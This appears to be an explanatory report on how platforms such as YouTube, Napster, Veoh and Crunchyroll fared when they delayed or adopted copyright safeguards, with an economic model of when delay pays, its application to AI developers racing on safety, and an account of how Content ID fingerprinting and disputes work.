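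LimeWire, another file-sharing program, carried on for five more years. In 2006 it introduced a filter but left it off by default. Judge Kimba Wood held the company liable in 2010, partly because it had done little to reduce infringement. She noted that LimeWire stopped users from sharing songs bought from its own online store. Because it could block files and did so to protect its own sales, LimeWire is one of the clearest cases of deferral among the eight.

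### Veoh and Megaupload

Veoh was a video site much like YouTube. It removed videos when copyright owners complained, and its software then blocked identical copies. In 2007 it adopted fingerprinting software from Audible Magic, which also supplied YouTube. Veoh ran the software on both old and new uploads and removed more than 60,000 videos.

Universal Music sued Veoh that September and later added several of its investors as defendants. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009 but filed for bankruptcy in February 2010. Its founder, Dmitry Shapiro, blamed the economy and the distraction of the legal battles. The Ninth Circuit upheld the victory in 2011 and again in 2013, after the business was gone. YouTube had also been drawing a far larger audience, so Veoh might have failed even without the lawsuit.

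Veoh is an imperfect example of growing first and complying later, because it began fingerprinting in the same year as YouTube, when its business was much smaller than YouTube's. Its case suggests a fairly careful company can fail for the same reasons as a careless one.

Megaupload let users upload files and share them through links. It gave copyright owners a tool to request removals, but according to the US indictment of January 2012, the tool disabled only the reported link and left the file available through others. Prosecutors also alleged that Megaupload had paid people who uploaded popular files and had earned more than $175 million from its crimes. The authorities seized its domain names and had its assets frozen, which closed the business before any trial. Its founder, Kim Dotcom, spent more than a decade fighting extradition from New Zealand.

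### Crunchyroll and Facebook

Crunchyroll began in 2006 as a site where fans uploaded Japanese animation, often with subtitles they had written themselves. Early in 2008 the venture capital firm Venrock invested about $4 million, although much of the catalogue was unlicensed. American distributors that had paid for licences objected. In January 2009 Crunchyroll removed the unlicensed videos and began streaming new episodes under a deal with the broadcaster TV Tokyo.

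Crunchyroll could offer the Japanese studios an audience it had already gathered in one place. These foreign fans were watching pirated episodes within days of broadcast because they had few legal ways to see them. Crunchyroll also switched to licensed episodes while it was still small, before any court had ruled against it.

Facebook was already the largest social network when its video service took off. Many of the most popular clips were copies of other people's YouTube videos. The advertising agency Ogilvy and the analytics firm Tubular Labs counted 725 re-uploads among Facebook's 1,000 most popular videos in the first quarter of 2015. Facebook had been using Audible Magic, but this did little for YouTube creators whose clips were copied. In April 2016, Facebook introduced Rights Manager, which let owners find and block copies of their videos.

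YouTube had launched Content ID more than eight years earlier, so Facebook could hardly argue that nobody knew how to match video. We have less evidence about Facebook's motives, because no lawsuit brought out internal messages like those from YouTube. Unlike the other seven, Facebook already had market power when its video service was new, so it had little reason to fear that a fight over copied clips would ruin the whole business.

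### What separated the survivors from the failures?

All three survivors stored the videos on servers they controlled, so they could delete infringing copies and keep the rest. Grokster and LimeWire could not do this because the files were on users' computers. But Veoh and Megaupload also controlled their servers and did not survive, and the court could order Napster to filter because Napster controlled its index. Having no one in control can even help a technology last. Samuelson notes that file-sharers still widely use BitTorrent, a file-sharing method that does not depend on any one company.

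The safe harbour explains more about which platforms won in court than about which stayed in business. It protected both YouTube and Veoh, but only YouTube survived. Crunchyroll survived without having to prove in court that it qualified.

Money helps explain why those two companies fared differently. Google could pay lawyers for seven years of litigation with Viacom, while Veoh, which had raised about $70 million from investors, could not outlast Universal. Yet a rich backer did not save Napster. The media group Bertelsmann began working with Napster in October 2000 and lent it tens of millions of dollars. Other music companies later sued Bertelsmann for keeping Napster going, and Bertelsmann paid hundreds of millions to settle. Megaupload had plenty of its own money, but the authorities froze it.

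Licences can turn a likely opponent into a partner. Universal's chief executive publicly accused YouTube of infringement in September 2006, but the label signed a licence with YouTube a month later, on the day Google announced it was buying the site. Universal and two other major labels reportedly received small stakes in YouTube as part of their deals, so they profited from the sale. Veoh had partners too, including Sony BMG, ABC and ESPN, but not Universal, whose opposition alone was enough to ruin it.

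Facebook shows that a large company can put off licensing music. It signed its first major music deal, with Universal, only at the end of 2017. X, formerly Twitter, held out against music publishers for years. The publishers sued in 2023 over thousands of alleged infringements, and the two sides settled in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *X and music publishers quietly settle opposing lawsuits*).

Timing matters partly because a service may become so popular that judges hesitate to ban it. Samuelson points out that Google's searchable library of scanned books was in wide use before courts ruled on it. Americans also bought millions of video recorders while Sony's Betamax case was going through the courts. Google and Sony both won, but judges shut down Napster, which was also popular, about two years after it opened.

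The timing of controls matches the platforms' outcomes somewhat better. YouTube and Crunchyroll introduced controls before a court ruled on their conduct, whereas Napster waited for a court order. Veoh is again an exception, because it had filters two years before its first victory over Universal and still went bankrupt.

Across the eight cases, the platforms that survived were those that could remove infringing material and either came to terms with the main copyright owners or could keep paying to fight the ones that refused. YouTube did some of both, Crunchyroll made deals, and Facebook could afford to wait. Veoh could remove videos, but it could neither satisfy Universal nor afford to keep fighting it.

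### What did *Cox v. Sony* change?

In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited contributory infringement to services that induce infringement or are tailored to it. The decision protected Cox, an internet provider that had done very little about subscribers who shared music illegally. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices in 2013 and 2014. Cox had a 13-strike policy and cut off only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years, while it disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

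Courts had already ruled that Cox's policy was too weak to qualify for the safe harbour. The jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but only seven backed the narrower rule, while Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting. Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet providers would no longer need its protection.

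Sites that store users' uploads still need the safe harbour. Ochoa explains that they can face claims for direct infringement, where the site itself did the copying or displaying, and for vicarious liability. Neither requires proof of intent, and the safe harbour protects against both. Cox escaped vicarious liability because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether they infringed or not. But a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* says copyright owners could more easily show that infringing clips draw viewers to a video site.

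It is less clear what happens when a site ignores a notice about a particular file. *Getting Online Copyright Right* suggests that hosts may now argue they had no intent to infringe even after receiving one. The first rulings differ. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, describes a California case about 111 photographs that Twitter allegedly left up after the photographer complained. Six days after the Cox decision, the judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that Twitter may have infringed directly by ignoring the notices. In June another California judge rejected a similar argument against YouTube. Goldman thinks the Twitter ruling could be overturned on every point.

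The Cox rule would probably have saved few of the services that failed. Grokster and LimeWire lost because they had encouraged infringement, which is still unlawful. The contributory claim against Napster depended heavily on what Napster knew and would be weaker today, but the vicarious claim would remain. Veoh would have had another defence, but it had already won in court, and its problem was the cost of the litigation.

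The decision matters more for a company now deciding whether to delay a filter. Such a company faces less legal risk than before for knowing about infringement, but just as much for advertising it. The majority also counted Cox's warnings and its few disconnections as evidence that it had discouraged infringement, so even weak measures can help in court. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, has already cited the decision to try to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that the decision does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

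### How much can eight cases tell us?

These eight services don't show how often growing first succeeds. Three of the eight survived, or 38%, but even if they had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. They also weren't chosen at random. People remember them because they became huge or produced famous lawsuits, and many smaller sites disappeared without doing either. In October 2006, for example, Universal sued two video sites, Bolt and Grouper. Bolt soon went out of business. Sony, which had just bought Grouper, later turned it into the streaming service Crackle.

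A fair test would also include companies that obtained licences first, and their record is mixed. Apple's iTunes Store opened in 2003 with licences from all the major labels and became the largest music retailer in the United States. Pressplay, a licensed service owned by Sony and Universal, opened in late 2001 and was sold to Roxio for about $40 million in 2003. Google Video screened its uploads and lost to YouTube. Without knowing how often such companies fail, we can't say whether growing first improved a company's chances of success.

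The explanation that fits all eight cases deserves some suspicion too. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and eight services can cover at most a quarter of those combinations. With so few cases, it is easy to find a rule afterwards that fits them all, and a ninth case could contradict it.

Luck also played a part. Ochoa recounts that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony in the Betamax case, and that Sony won only because Justice O'Connor changed her mind. That ruling shaped the law for every service in the table.

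The record is much more useful for ruling out simple claims, since one counterexample is enough to do that. Napster, LimeWire and Megaupload each had tens of millions of users when the courts or the police stopped them, so a large audience alone does not protect a company. Veoh shows that obeying the law is not enough either. Crunchyroll started with unlicensed material but became a licensed business while it was still small, so a company that starts that way can comply before it has market power.

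## When does delaying a safeguard pay?

Delaying a safeguard pays when it raises a company's chance of winning the market enough to outweigh the later penalties and extra costs. Eight platforms are too few to show how often that happens, but a simple model can show what it depends on. In the model, the chance of winning matters far more than the size of the fine, partly because a company can't lose more than it owns.

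### A worked example

Suppose a company can launch without a safeguard or build the safeguard first. It wins the market with probability p_d if it delays and p_c if it complies early, and winning is worth V. A company that delays and wins then pays K_late to add the safeguard, and with probability q it also pays a penalty of L. A company that delays and loses pays nothing, because it has closed or has nothing left to take. Building the safeguard first costs K_early, win or lose. Delay has the higher expected payoff if:

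p_d(V − qL − K_late) > p_cV − K_early

As an invented example, let p_d be 0.4, p_c 0.1, V 1,000, q 0.5, L 400, K_late 100 and K_early 20, with money in millions of dollars. Delaying is then worth 0.4 × (1,000 − 200 − 100), or 280, and complying early is worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 20, or 80. The 40% chance of winning is close to the platforms' record, since three of the eight survived. The drop to 10% represents the users a safeguard turns away early on. YouTube's founders feared losing most of their views this way.

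Raising the fine is not enough to deter delay in this example. At a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to reach 1,400, but a winner that has paid for its safeguard has only 900 left. With a 50% chance of losing all 900, delaying is still worth 180, more than twice as much as complying early. The fine must also become more likely, because a fine of 900 deters delay only if its probability is at least about 78%.

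The table shows how far each quantity would have to move, with the others unchanged, before delay stopped paying.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Delay stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_d | Chance of winning after delaying | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| p_c | Chance of winning after complying early | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| V | Value of winning | 1,000 | No value |
| q | Chance of a penalty | 0.5 | No value, unless L also rises |
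| L | Size of the penalty | 400 | 1,400, which the company cannot pay |
| K_late | Cost of adding the safeguard later | 100 | 600 |
| K_early | Cost of building it first | 20 | −180, meaning someone pays the company 180 |

Delay is the better choice here even if it raises the chance of winning only from 10% to 12%. It is still better in a less valuable market, because the winner also has less to lose. If V were 300, the winner would have 200 left after adding the safeguard, and a 50% chance of losing all of it. Delay would be worth 40 and early compliance 10.

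The model assumes that a company is indifferent to risk, and it leaves out timing. Many founders would probably dislike the gamble more than these averages suggest, while an investor with stakes in dozens of start-ups can spread the risk. Accounting for timing makes delay more attractive, because penalties tend to come late. Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube lasted seven years, and at an interest rate of 10%, a penalty of 400 due in seven years is equivalent to about 205 today.

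### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

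In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The socially best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that is always liable for its accidents, but owns less than the harm it could cause, can lose only what it owns, so it weighs the cost of care against the expected loss of its assets. It therefore takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

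A negligence rule works better because it makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. Even a company that could not pay for all the harm may then find proper care worthwhile, since it removes the liability altogether. The worked example already assumes that early compliance removes any risk of a penalty, and delay is still more profitable.

The same fine can deter an established company but not a start-up. If the company in the example also owned another business worth 600, it could pay 1,400, and a fine slightly above that would make it comply early. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have assets and some control over the risky company, such as its parent. Music companies sued Bertelsmann, a backer that could pay, for keeping Napster going, but by then it was too late to change how Napster behaved.

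Insurance can also put more money at stake, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If it owns $30,000 and insures against $100,000 of liability, 70% of the premium covers losses it would never have paid. Governments can make insurance compulsory, so that the company pays for the expected harm in advance. Shavell shows that this works if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise it can make the company less careful, because a fully insured company has nothing to lose by being careless. An insurer could probably confirm whether an AI developer runs an age check, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's safety tests would catch a dangerous ability.

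Another option is to let only companies with enough assets enter the market. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can keep out companies that ought to be allowed in. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but is expected to cause only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude operators who were willing to pay the $100,000.

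A company must follow a pre-launch safety rule even if it couldn't pay for the harm its product might cause, but the regulator has to know which steps to require. Criminal liability can also deter people who have no more money to lose, though Shavell points out that imprisoning them is costly for society.

### Growing until the rules change

So far we have assumed that the chance and size of the penalty are fixed, but a growing company may be able to reduce both. This is central to regulatory entrepreneurship, the strategy of building a business that depends on changing the law. Barry and Pollman describe how Uber fought a proposal by New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed waits of 25 minutes and directed users to a petition. Users and drivers sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan, at least for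 a time. In some cities, Uber had also cut fares so much that it was in effect paying people to ride, which brought in customers who could also support it as voters.

In the worked example, if popularity cut the chance of a penalty from 50% to 25%, delay would be worth 320 instead of 280. If the company got the rule abolished and never had to add the safeguard, delay would be worth 400.

According to Barry and Pollman, the strategy suits businesses that can add users quickly, contact them easily and appeal to rich and poor alike. Chatbots fit this description well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. But Barry and Pollman find that local and state laws are usually easier to change than national ones, so a developer facing a national safety law would have a harder fight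 than Uber had in New York. Even at state level, money does not guarantee success. One group spent over $20 million on a ballot initiative to gain the exclusive right to grow recreational marijuana in Ohio, and lost.

The kind of penalty matters too. A company may treat a modest civil fine as a business expense, as Uber did when it paid its drivers' fines in Paris. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a crime punishable by prison, and Barry and Pollman report that this has made mobile payment companies more cautious. A company's popularity might still deter prosecutors, but if it doesn't, executives could go to prison.

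### Using a safeguard against competitors

A company that has already paid for a safeguard may gain if the law makes competitors pay for it too. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) introduced a theory of how firms can gain by raising competitors' costs. Their *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) developed the theory and compared this approach with predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive a competitor out. Raising a competitor's costs is a more credible threat and can be profitable even if the competitor stays in business. It also doesn't necessarily require market power in the classical sense. For example, a firm can buy more of an input than it needs, which raises the price for everyone else.

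Safety rules can have the same effect. Suppose the winner in the worked example has added its safeguard, and a newcomer has an 8% chance of taking the market from it. The newcomer's expected prize is 80. If a new law requires companies to add a safeguard before launch, at a cost of 100, the newcomer stays out. The winner, which has already paid for its safeguard, becomes more secure. A company that once put off a safeguard can therefore have commercial reasons to support making it compulsory.

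Requiring safeguards before launch stops newcomers from delaying them, but it may also protect a company that delayed successfully. Exempting small companies lets newcomers in but allows them to delay again. Corporate support for regulation is also hard to interpret, because a company that sincerely fears a disaster may recommend the same law as one that fears competition. It helps to check whether the company also supports obligations that would burden it as much as a newcomer.

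### What happens when AI developers race?

Competition can make companies delay even when all of them would prefer a rule against it. Suppose four identical companies compete for the market in the worked example. If all four delay, each has a 25% chance of winning and expects 0.25 × 700, or 175. If all four comply first, each expects 250 − 20, or 230. But each company does better by delaying, whatever the others do. With the original odds, a company that delays while the others comply expects 280 instead of 230, and one that complies while the others delay expects 80 instead of 175.

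*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this problem as a race between two teams to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which costs money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish takes a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. If a team that skipped precautions wins, a disaster may wipe out all its gains. Teams tend to copy strategies that have earned more.

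Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster. If both teams skip them, they share the prize sooner but risk losing it in a disaster. They do better than two safe teams if 1.5 times their chance of avoiding disaster is more than 1, which means a risk below about 33%. An unsafe team gains even more against a safe one, because it takes the whole prize. Teams therefore skip precautions until the risk reaches about 78%. (The same figure appears in the worked example by coincidence.) Between 33% and 78%, teams tend to skip precautions even though both would be better off if both were safe.

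Han and his co-authors then let safe teams punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them, though this slows the punishing team too. In the middle range of risk, sanctions reduce unsafe behaviour even when they slow both teams equally. At low risk, very effective sanctions also suppress fast development that would have left the teams better off, which the paper calls over-regulation.

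Rewards, which speed up safe teams, avoid over-regulation, but in the middle range they usually work less well than sanctions, except when they are both large and very effective for their cost. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. To change the result of the worked example, a reward would have to give an early complier an extra 200, a fifth of the whole market's value.

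Voluntary commitments can combine some of the advantages of both. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that can promise each other to be safe and punish only those that break the promise. At low risk, most teams make no promise and develop quickly. At intermediate risk, teams that promise and punish cheats are the most successful. At high risk, teams are safe without a promise. But if punishing a cheat hurts the punisher nearly as much as the cheat, some teams promise and then cheat. An outside institution can do the punishing instead. The result depends on the threat of punishment, so it gives little support to a published safety policy that a company can drop without consequences.

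These papers probably overstate the danger of over-regulation, because their model counts only the racing teams' payoffs. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe winner's gains but does no harm to bystanders. If it included harm to the public, quick and unsafe development would be beneficial in fewer cases.

The chance that a regulator will catch an unsafe company also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators, licensed by the government, to a model of the race. Paying these regulators only when they catch someone works badly, because companies can see how thorough a regulator is and behave safely when they expect to be caught. A thorough regulator therefore catches few offenders and earns too little to cover the cost of being thorough. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found.

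People may not respond to risk as calmly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps instead of one and earned them more immediately, but it raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option.

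Participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, though that finding was weaker and came from an unplanned analysis. The participants were individuals playing a short game, so the results may not carry over to companies with lawyers and boards. But the results suggest that a developer may pay more attention to what its competitors do than to a larger penalty.

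### What could make early safeguards pay for AI developers?

Business customers could reward a developer for complying early. In the worked example, complying early becomes the better choice once it raises the company's chance of winning from 10% to 30%. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. In one of its examples, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency is willing to pay for a safer model.

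Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its spending. His model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It is also theoretical, so it explains why business customers might demand safety but doesn't measure how many do. Buyers also need to be able to recognise a safe product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI with aviation software, where customers cannot judge safety for themselves.

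**Weak network effects**, like those of chatbots, reduce the advantage of launching first. Askell and her co-authors add that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some studies find this outweighs the benefits of being first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for mostly assuming that the winner takes everything, which need not be true of AI. If several developers can prosper, one that launches a few months late may lose some sales but stay in business. However, Askell and her co-authors note that companies can still benefit from speed in a race without a finish line if they must keep working to stay ahead.

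**Easy switching** helps less reliably. If AI agents erode switching costs, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts, winning will become less valuable, but in the worked example lowering that value never makes early compliance the better choice. Easy switching helps if customers leave unsafe products or a careful latecomer can win them over. But customers could just as easily leave a careful developer for one whose product has fewer restrictions.

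**An early scandal** could ruin a company before it wins the market, but delay in the example pays until the chance of such a collapse reaches about 71%. Scandals have not kept the public away from AI as a whole. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Hundreds of millions of people still use the technology. These totals don't show whether the companies responsible lost customers to safer competitors, which is what matters for the decision to delay.

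**Staff pressure** can make delay less profitable if skilled employees leave or refuse to work on an unsafe product. Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, point out that employees at technology companies have shown they care about the effects of what they build. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. In the worked example, though, losing staff would have to halve the value of winning before early compliance became the better choice. At Google, several managers objected to loosening Google Video's copyright screening, but the company then bought YouTube and kept YouTube's looser policy.

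**Irreversible harm** gives a developer a reason to be careful if a disaster would destroy the developer too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can race or slow down while safety research catches up. In this model, slowing down is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety research advances faster and the companies are more patient. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for this kind of slowdown.

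But a developer that slows down bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as a cause of racing distinct from impatience and the contest for the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds conditions under which companies deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money by doing so. The paper argues that liability for the damage can deter developers in advance, even though nobody could enforce it after an existential catastrophe. Shavell's argument casts doubt on this, because a threat to collect more than a company owns deters it no more than a threat to take everything it has.

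Grey and Segerie observe that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and then build better safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards before launching new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers probably lose few customers by adding such a safeguard, because hardly anyone uses a chatbot for that purpose. They have more incentive to delay a safeguard that many ordinary users would notice, such as an age check.

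## How does YouTube's automatic copyright system work?

Content ID compares uploads with recordings that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, it applies the response the owner chose in advance, which is usually to leave the video up and take the advertising revenue. It can recognise a song playing behind a wedding speech but can't determine whether the couple had permission to use it. If the uploader objects, the claimant rules on the objection first.

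### What the copyright owner supplies

Suppose someone uploads a wedding video with a well-known song in the background. The song involves two copyrights. One covers the composition and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers a particular recording and usually belongs to a record label. A cover version is a new recording of the same composition.

Before Content ID can recognise the song, someone has to give YouTube a copy of the recording, called a reference file. The label also says where it owns the rights and what YouTube should do about matches. Publishers may supply only ownership data, such as a two-thirds share of the composition in the United States. The system links this data to the label's recording by matching titles, artists and identification numbers. YouTube doesn't require all the information that matters legally. For example, owners don't have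 to enter the date on which a copyright expires, as Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) point out in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*.

YouTube makes a fingerprint of each reference file and each upload, then looks for matches. It can also scan older videos when copyright owners add new reference files, so a claim may arrive long after the upload.

### How fingerprinting works

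Two copies of a song can sound the same but be very different files, because compression and recording quality change the underlying data. YouTube's early block on identical files could therefore miss copies of the same song. To match them, a fingerprint has to describe the sound.

Google's engineers have published several ways to do this, though the code YouTube runs today may differ. One method, Waveprint, which Baluja and Covell, in *Content Fingerprinting Using Wavelets*, describe, works roughly as follows:

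1. The software turns the audio into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. It measures 32 bands of pitch in slices of 371 milliseconds, and starts a new slice every 11.6 milliseconds.
2. It cuts the picture into short segments and breaks each one down into wavelets, which are patterns that capture broad shapes and finer details. It keeps only the strongest, such as the top 200, and records whether each is positive or negative.
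3. It puts all the possible features in a random order and notes the position of the first one that the segment contains. Repeating this with other random orders, which are the same for every recording, gives a short row of numbers. This row is the segment's fingerprint.
4. It splits the row into pieces and looks up each piece in a separate index. Every reference fingerprint with an identical piece gets a vote.
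5. It compares the upload's whole fingerprint with those that got enough votes, then combines the results from successive segments.

The third step works because similar sounds produce similar rows. Suppose a segment of the upload has features 2, 5, 7 and 9, and the reference has 2, 5, 7 and 8. They have five different features between them and share three. Each of the five is equally likely to come first in a random order, so the two segments produce the same number 60% of the time. In a row of 25 numbers, about 15 would match.

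Baluja and Covell illustrate the voting with a row of 25 numbers. Three of its pieces find these matches:

| Piece of the upload's fingerprint | References with an identical piece |
|---|---|
| First | 12, 50, 92, 302 |
| Second | 7, 92, 102 |
| Last | 92, 102 |

Reference 92 gets three votes, reference 102 gets two and the others get one each. If the minimum is two, the software only has to make a full comparison with 92 and 102.

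Voting also helps the system recognize damaged copies. Suppose the row has five pieces of five numbers each, and a noisy copy of a song matches the original on 90% of the numbers. Each piece has a 59% chance of matching exactly, but the chance that at least two pieces match is 91%. For an unrelated song that matches on 20% of the numbers, the chance that at least two pieces match is about one in a million. A song has many segments, so the software can miss several and still identify it.

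Compression and background noise mostly disturb the weaker details, which the software discards in the second step. An upload that starts a fraction of a second later than the reference still produces a similar fingerprint, because neighbouring slices overlap so much that the spectrogram changes slowly.

Waveprint ranks the songs in its database by how well they match, so it returns a top result even when the right song is missing. In *Known-Audio Detection Using Waveprint*, Covell and Baluja added a check on whether the matching segments occur in the right order. A video site needs such a check because many uploads contain no registered material.

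Another Google method borrows from speech recognition. *Efficient and Robust Music Identification with Weighted Finite-State Transducers* (Mohri, Moreno and Weinstein, 2008) describes software that learns 1,024 elementary sounds, called music phonemes, and represents each song as a sequence of them. The software identifies a clip by finding the song that contains the clip's sequence. It was 99.4% accurate on undistorted audio, but its collection had only about 15,000 songs, far fewer than Audible Magic already had.

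### How the system recognises a cover version

If a wedding guest sings the song, the performance won't match the label's recording, so Content ID looks for a matching melody. A melody fingerprint records the steps between notes rather than the notes. C, E and G rise by four semitones and then three, as do D, F sharp and A, so a singer can change key without changing the fingerprint.

*The Intervalgram*, by Walters, Ross and Lyon, describes a Google method that summarises these steps over about 26 seconds of music. It averages the sound over longer periods towards the edges of that window, which lets it match somewhat faster or slower performances. Recognising covers is still much harder than recognising copies of the same recording. In a test with 80 pairs of performances, the method correctly matched 43. The researchers cared more about avoiding false matches than finding every cover, because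 they wanted a system that could run without human checks.

A recording match can produce claims for both the label and the publishers, because the database links the recording to its composition, but a melody match produces a claim only for the composition's owners.

### Blocking, tracking or taking the revenue

According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, copyright owners can block the video, track its viewing figures or monetise it by running advertisements and taking the revenue, which they sometimes share with the uploader. They can choose different responses for different countries.

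If co-owners disagree, Google's design lets any one of them block the video. If nobody wants to block it but someone doesn't want advertisements, the system only tracks it. The system monetises the video only if all the owners want it to. A publisher with a third of the composition could therefore block the wedding video even if the label and the other publisher would rather earn money from it.

The uploader can accept the claim, mute or replace the song, cut out the passage or file a dispute. A claim doesn't count as a copyright strike, the penalty that can eventually lead to someone losing their channel. But YouTube blocks vertical videos of one to three minutes that have an active claim, even if the copyright owner only wanted to track them.

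### What Content ID cannot judge

A match shows that a video contains a particular work, but not that the uploader has infringed copyright. That can depend on several things that a fingerprint doesn't contain:

- **Fair use.** A court deciding whether copying is fair use considers its purpose and its effect on the market, among other things. A music critic's excerpt and a pirated copy of the same passage can have identical fingerprints.
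- **Licences.** An uploader may have paid for the song or received permission to use it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, which campaigns for digital rights, says that licensed music still triggers claims.
- **Expired copyright.** A composition can be free to use in the United States but still protected in Europe. The system relies on owners to update their claims when protection ends.
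- **False or careless ownership data.** One news channel supplied a reference file that included NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, and even against NASA's own, as YouTube acknowledged in a report on its copyright tools.

Better fingerprinting would not solve these problems. In the NASA case, the system recognised the footage correctly but had the wrong information about who owned it. YouTube leaves most such mistakes to the dispute process, so they are corrected only if the uploader objects.

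### Who decides a dispute?

Until a dispute reaches court, the claimant makes most of the decisions.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The uploader says the claim is wrong | The claimant | 30 days, after which the claim expires |
| Appeal | The uploader challenges the claimant's refusal | The claimant | 7 days |
| Removal request | The claimant sends a formal takedown notice | YouTube, which checks whether the request is valid | The claimant can send one at any stage |
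| Counter-notice | The uploader swears that the removal was a mistake | The claimant, who must sue to keep the video down | 10 to 14 business days |
| Lawsuit | The claimant sues the uploader | A court | Depends on the court |

The claimant can answer the first dispute by releasing the claim, upholding it or requesting removal, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). If the claimant upholds it and the uploader appeals, the claimant must either release the claim or send a formal removal request. A removal request moves the dispute from YouTube's private system into the notice-and-takedown procedure of US law.

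Arnórsson and colleagues explain that YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue during the dispute and appeal, then pays it to whoever wins. This prevents a claimant from profiting by delaying its answer. The hold helps less when the claimant has blocked the video, because a blocked video earns no revenue.

An uploader who continues a dispute risks more than the claimant does. A successful removal request puts a strike on the channel, and three strikes within 90 days can lead YouTube to close the account and delete its videos. A claimant can also schedule a removal request to take effect in seven days, which gives the uploader time to withdraw the dispute. To send a counter-notice, the uploader must provide contact details and accept the authority of a US federal court. EFF argues that these risks lead people to drop disputes they should win.

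Even lawyers can find the process hard to follow. In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a video of a panel on how experts compare songs in copyright cases. Content ID flagged the video, which included parts of the songs. According to EFF, the school's copyright experts were certain that the video was lawful but could not work out whether the school might lose its channel if its dispute failed. The claims against the video eventually disappeared without explanation.

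YouTube says it does not mediate copyright disputes. It would need a large staff to judge fair use in millions of videos, and it could lose safe harbour protection if it refused a valid removal request. But the dispute process lets the party that benefits from the claim make the initial decision.

### Who can use Content ID?

YouTube gives only a few thousand organisations direct access to Content ID. Other copyright owners can pay an intermediary or use simpler tools.

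| Tool | Who can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Removal form | Any copyright owner | Requests the removal of particular videos and can block copies of them |
| Copyright Match Tool | Members of YouTube's revenue-sharing programme and people who have made a valid removal request | Finds likely copies, which the user must review |
| Content ID through an intermediary | Clients of music distributors and rights-management firms | Makes automatic claims, for a fee or a share of the revenue |
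| Direct access to Content ID | Organisations that YouTube approves, such as record labels and film studios | Makes automatic claims and lets the owner block, track or monetise |

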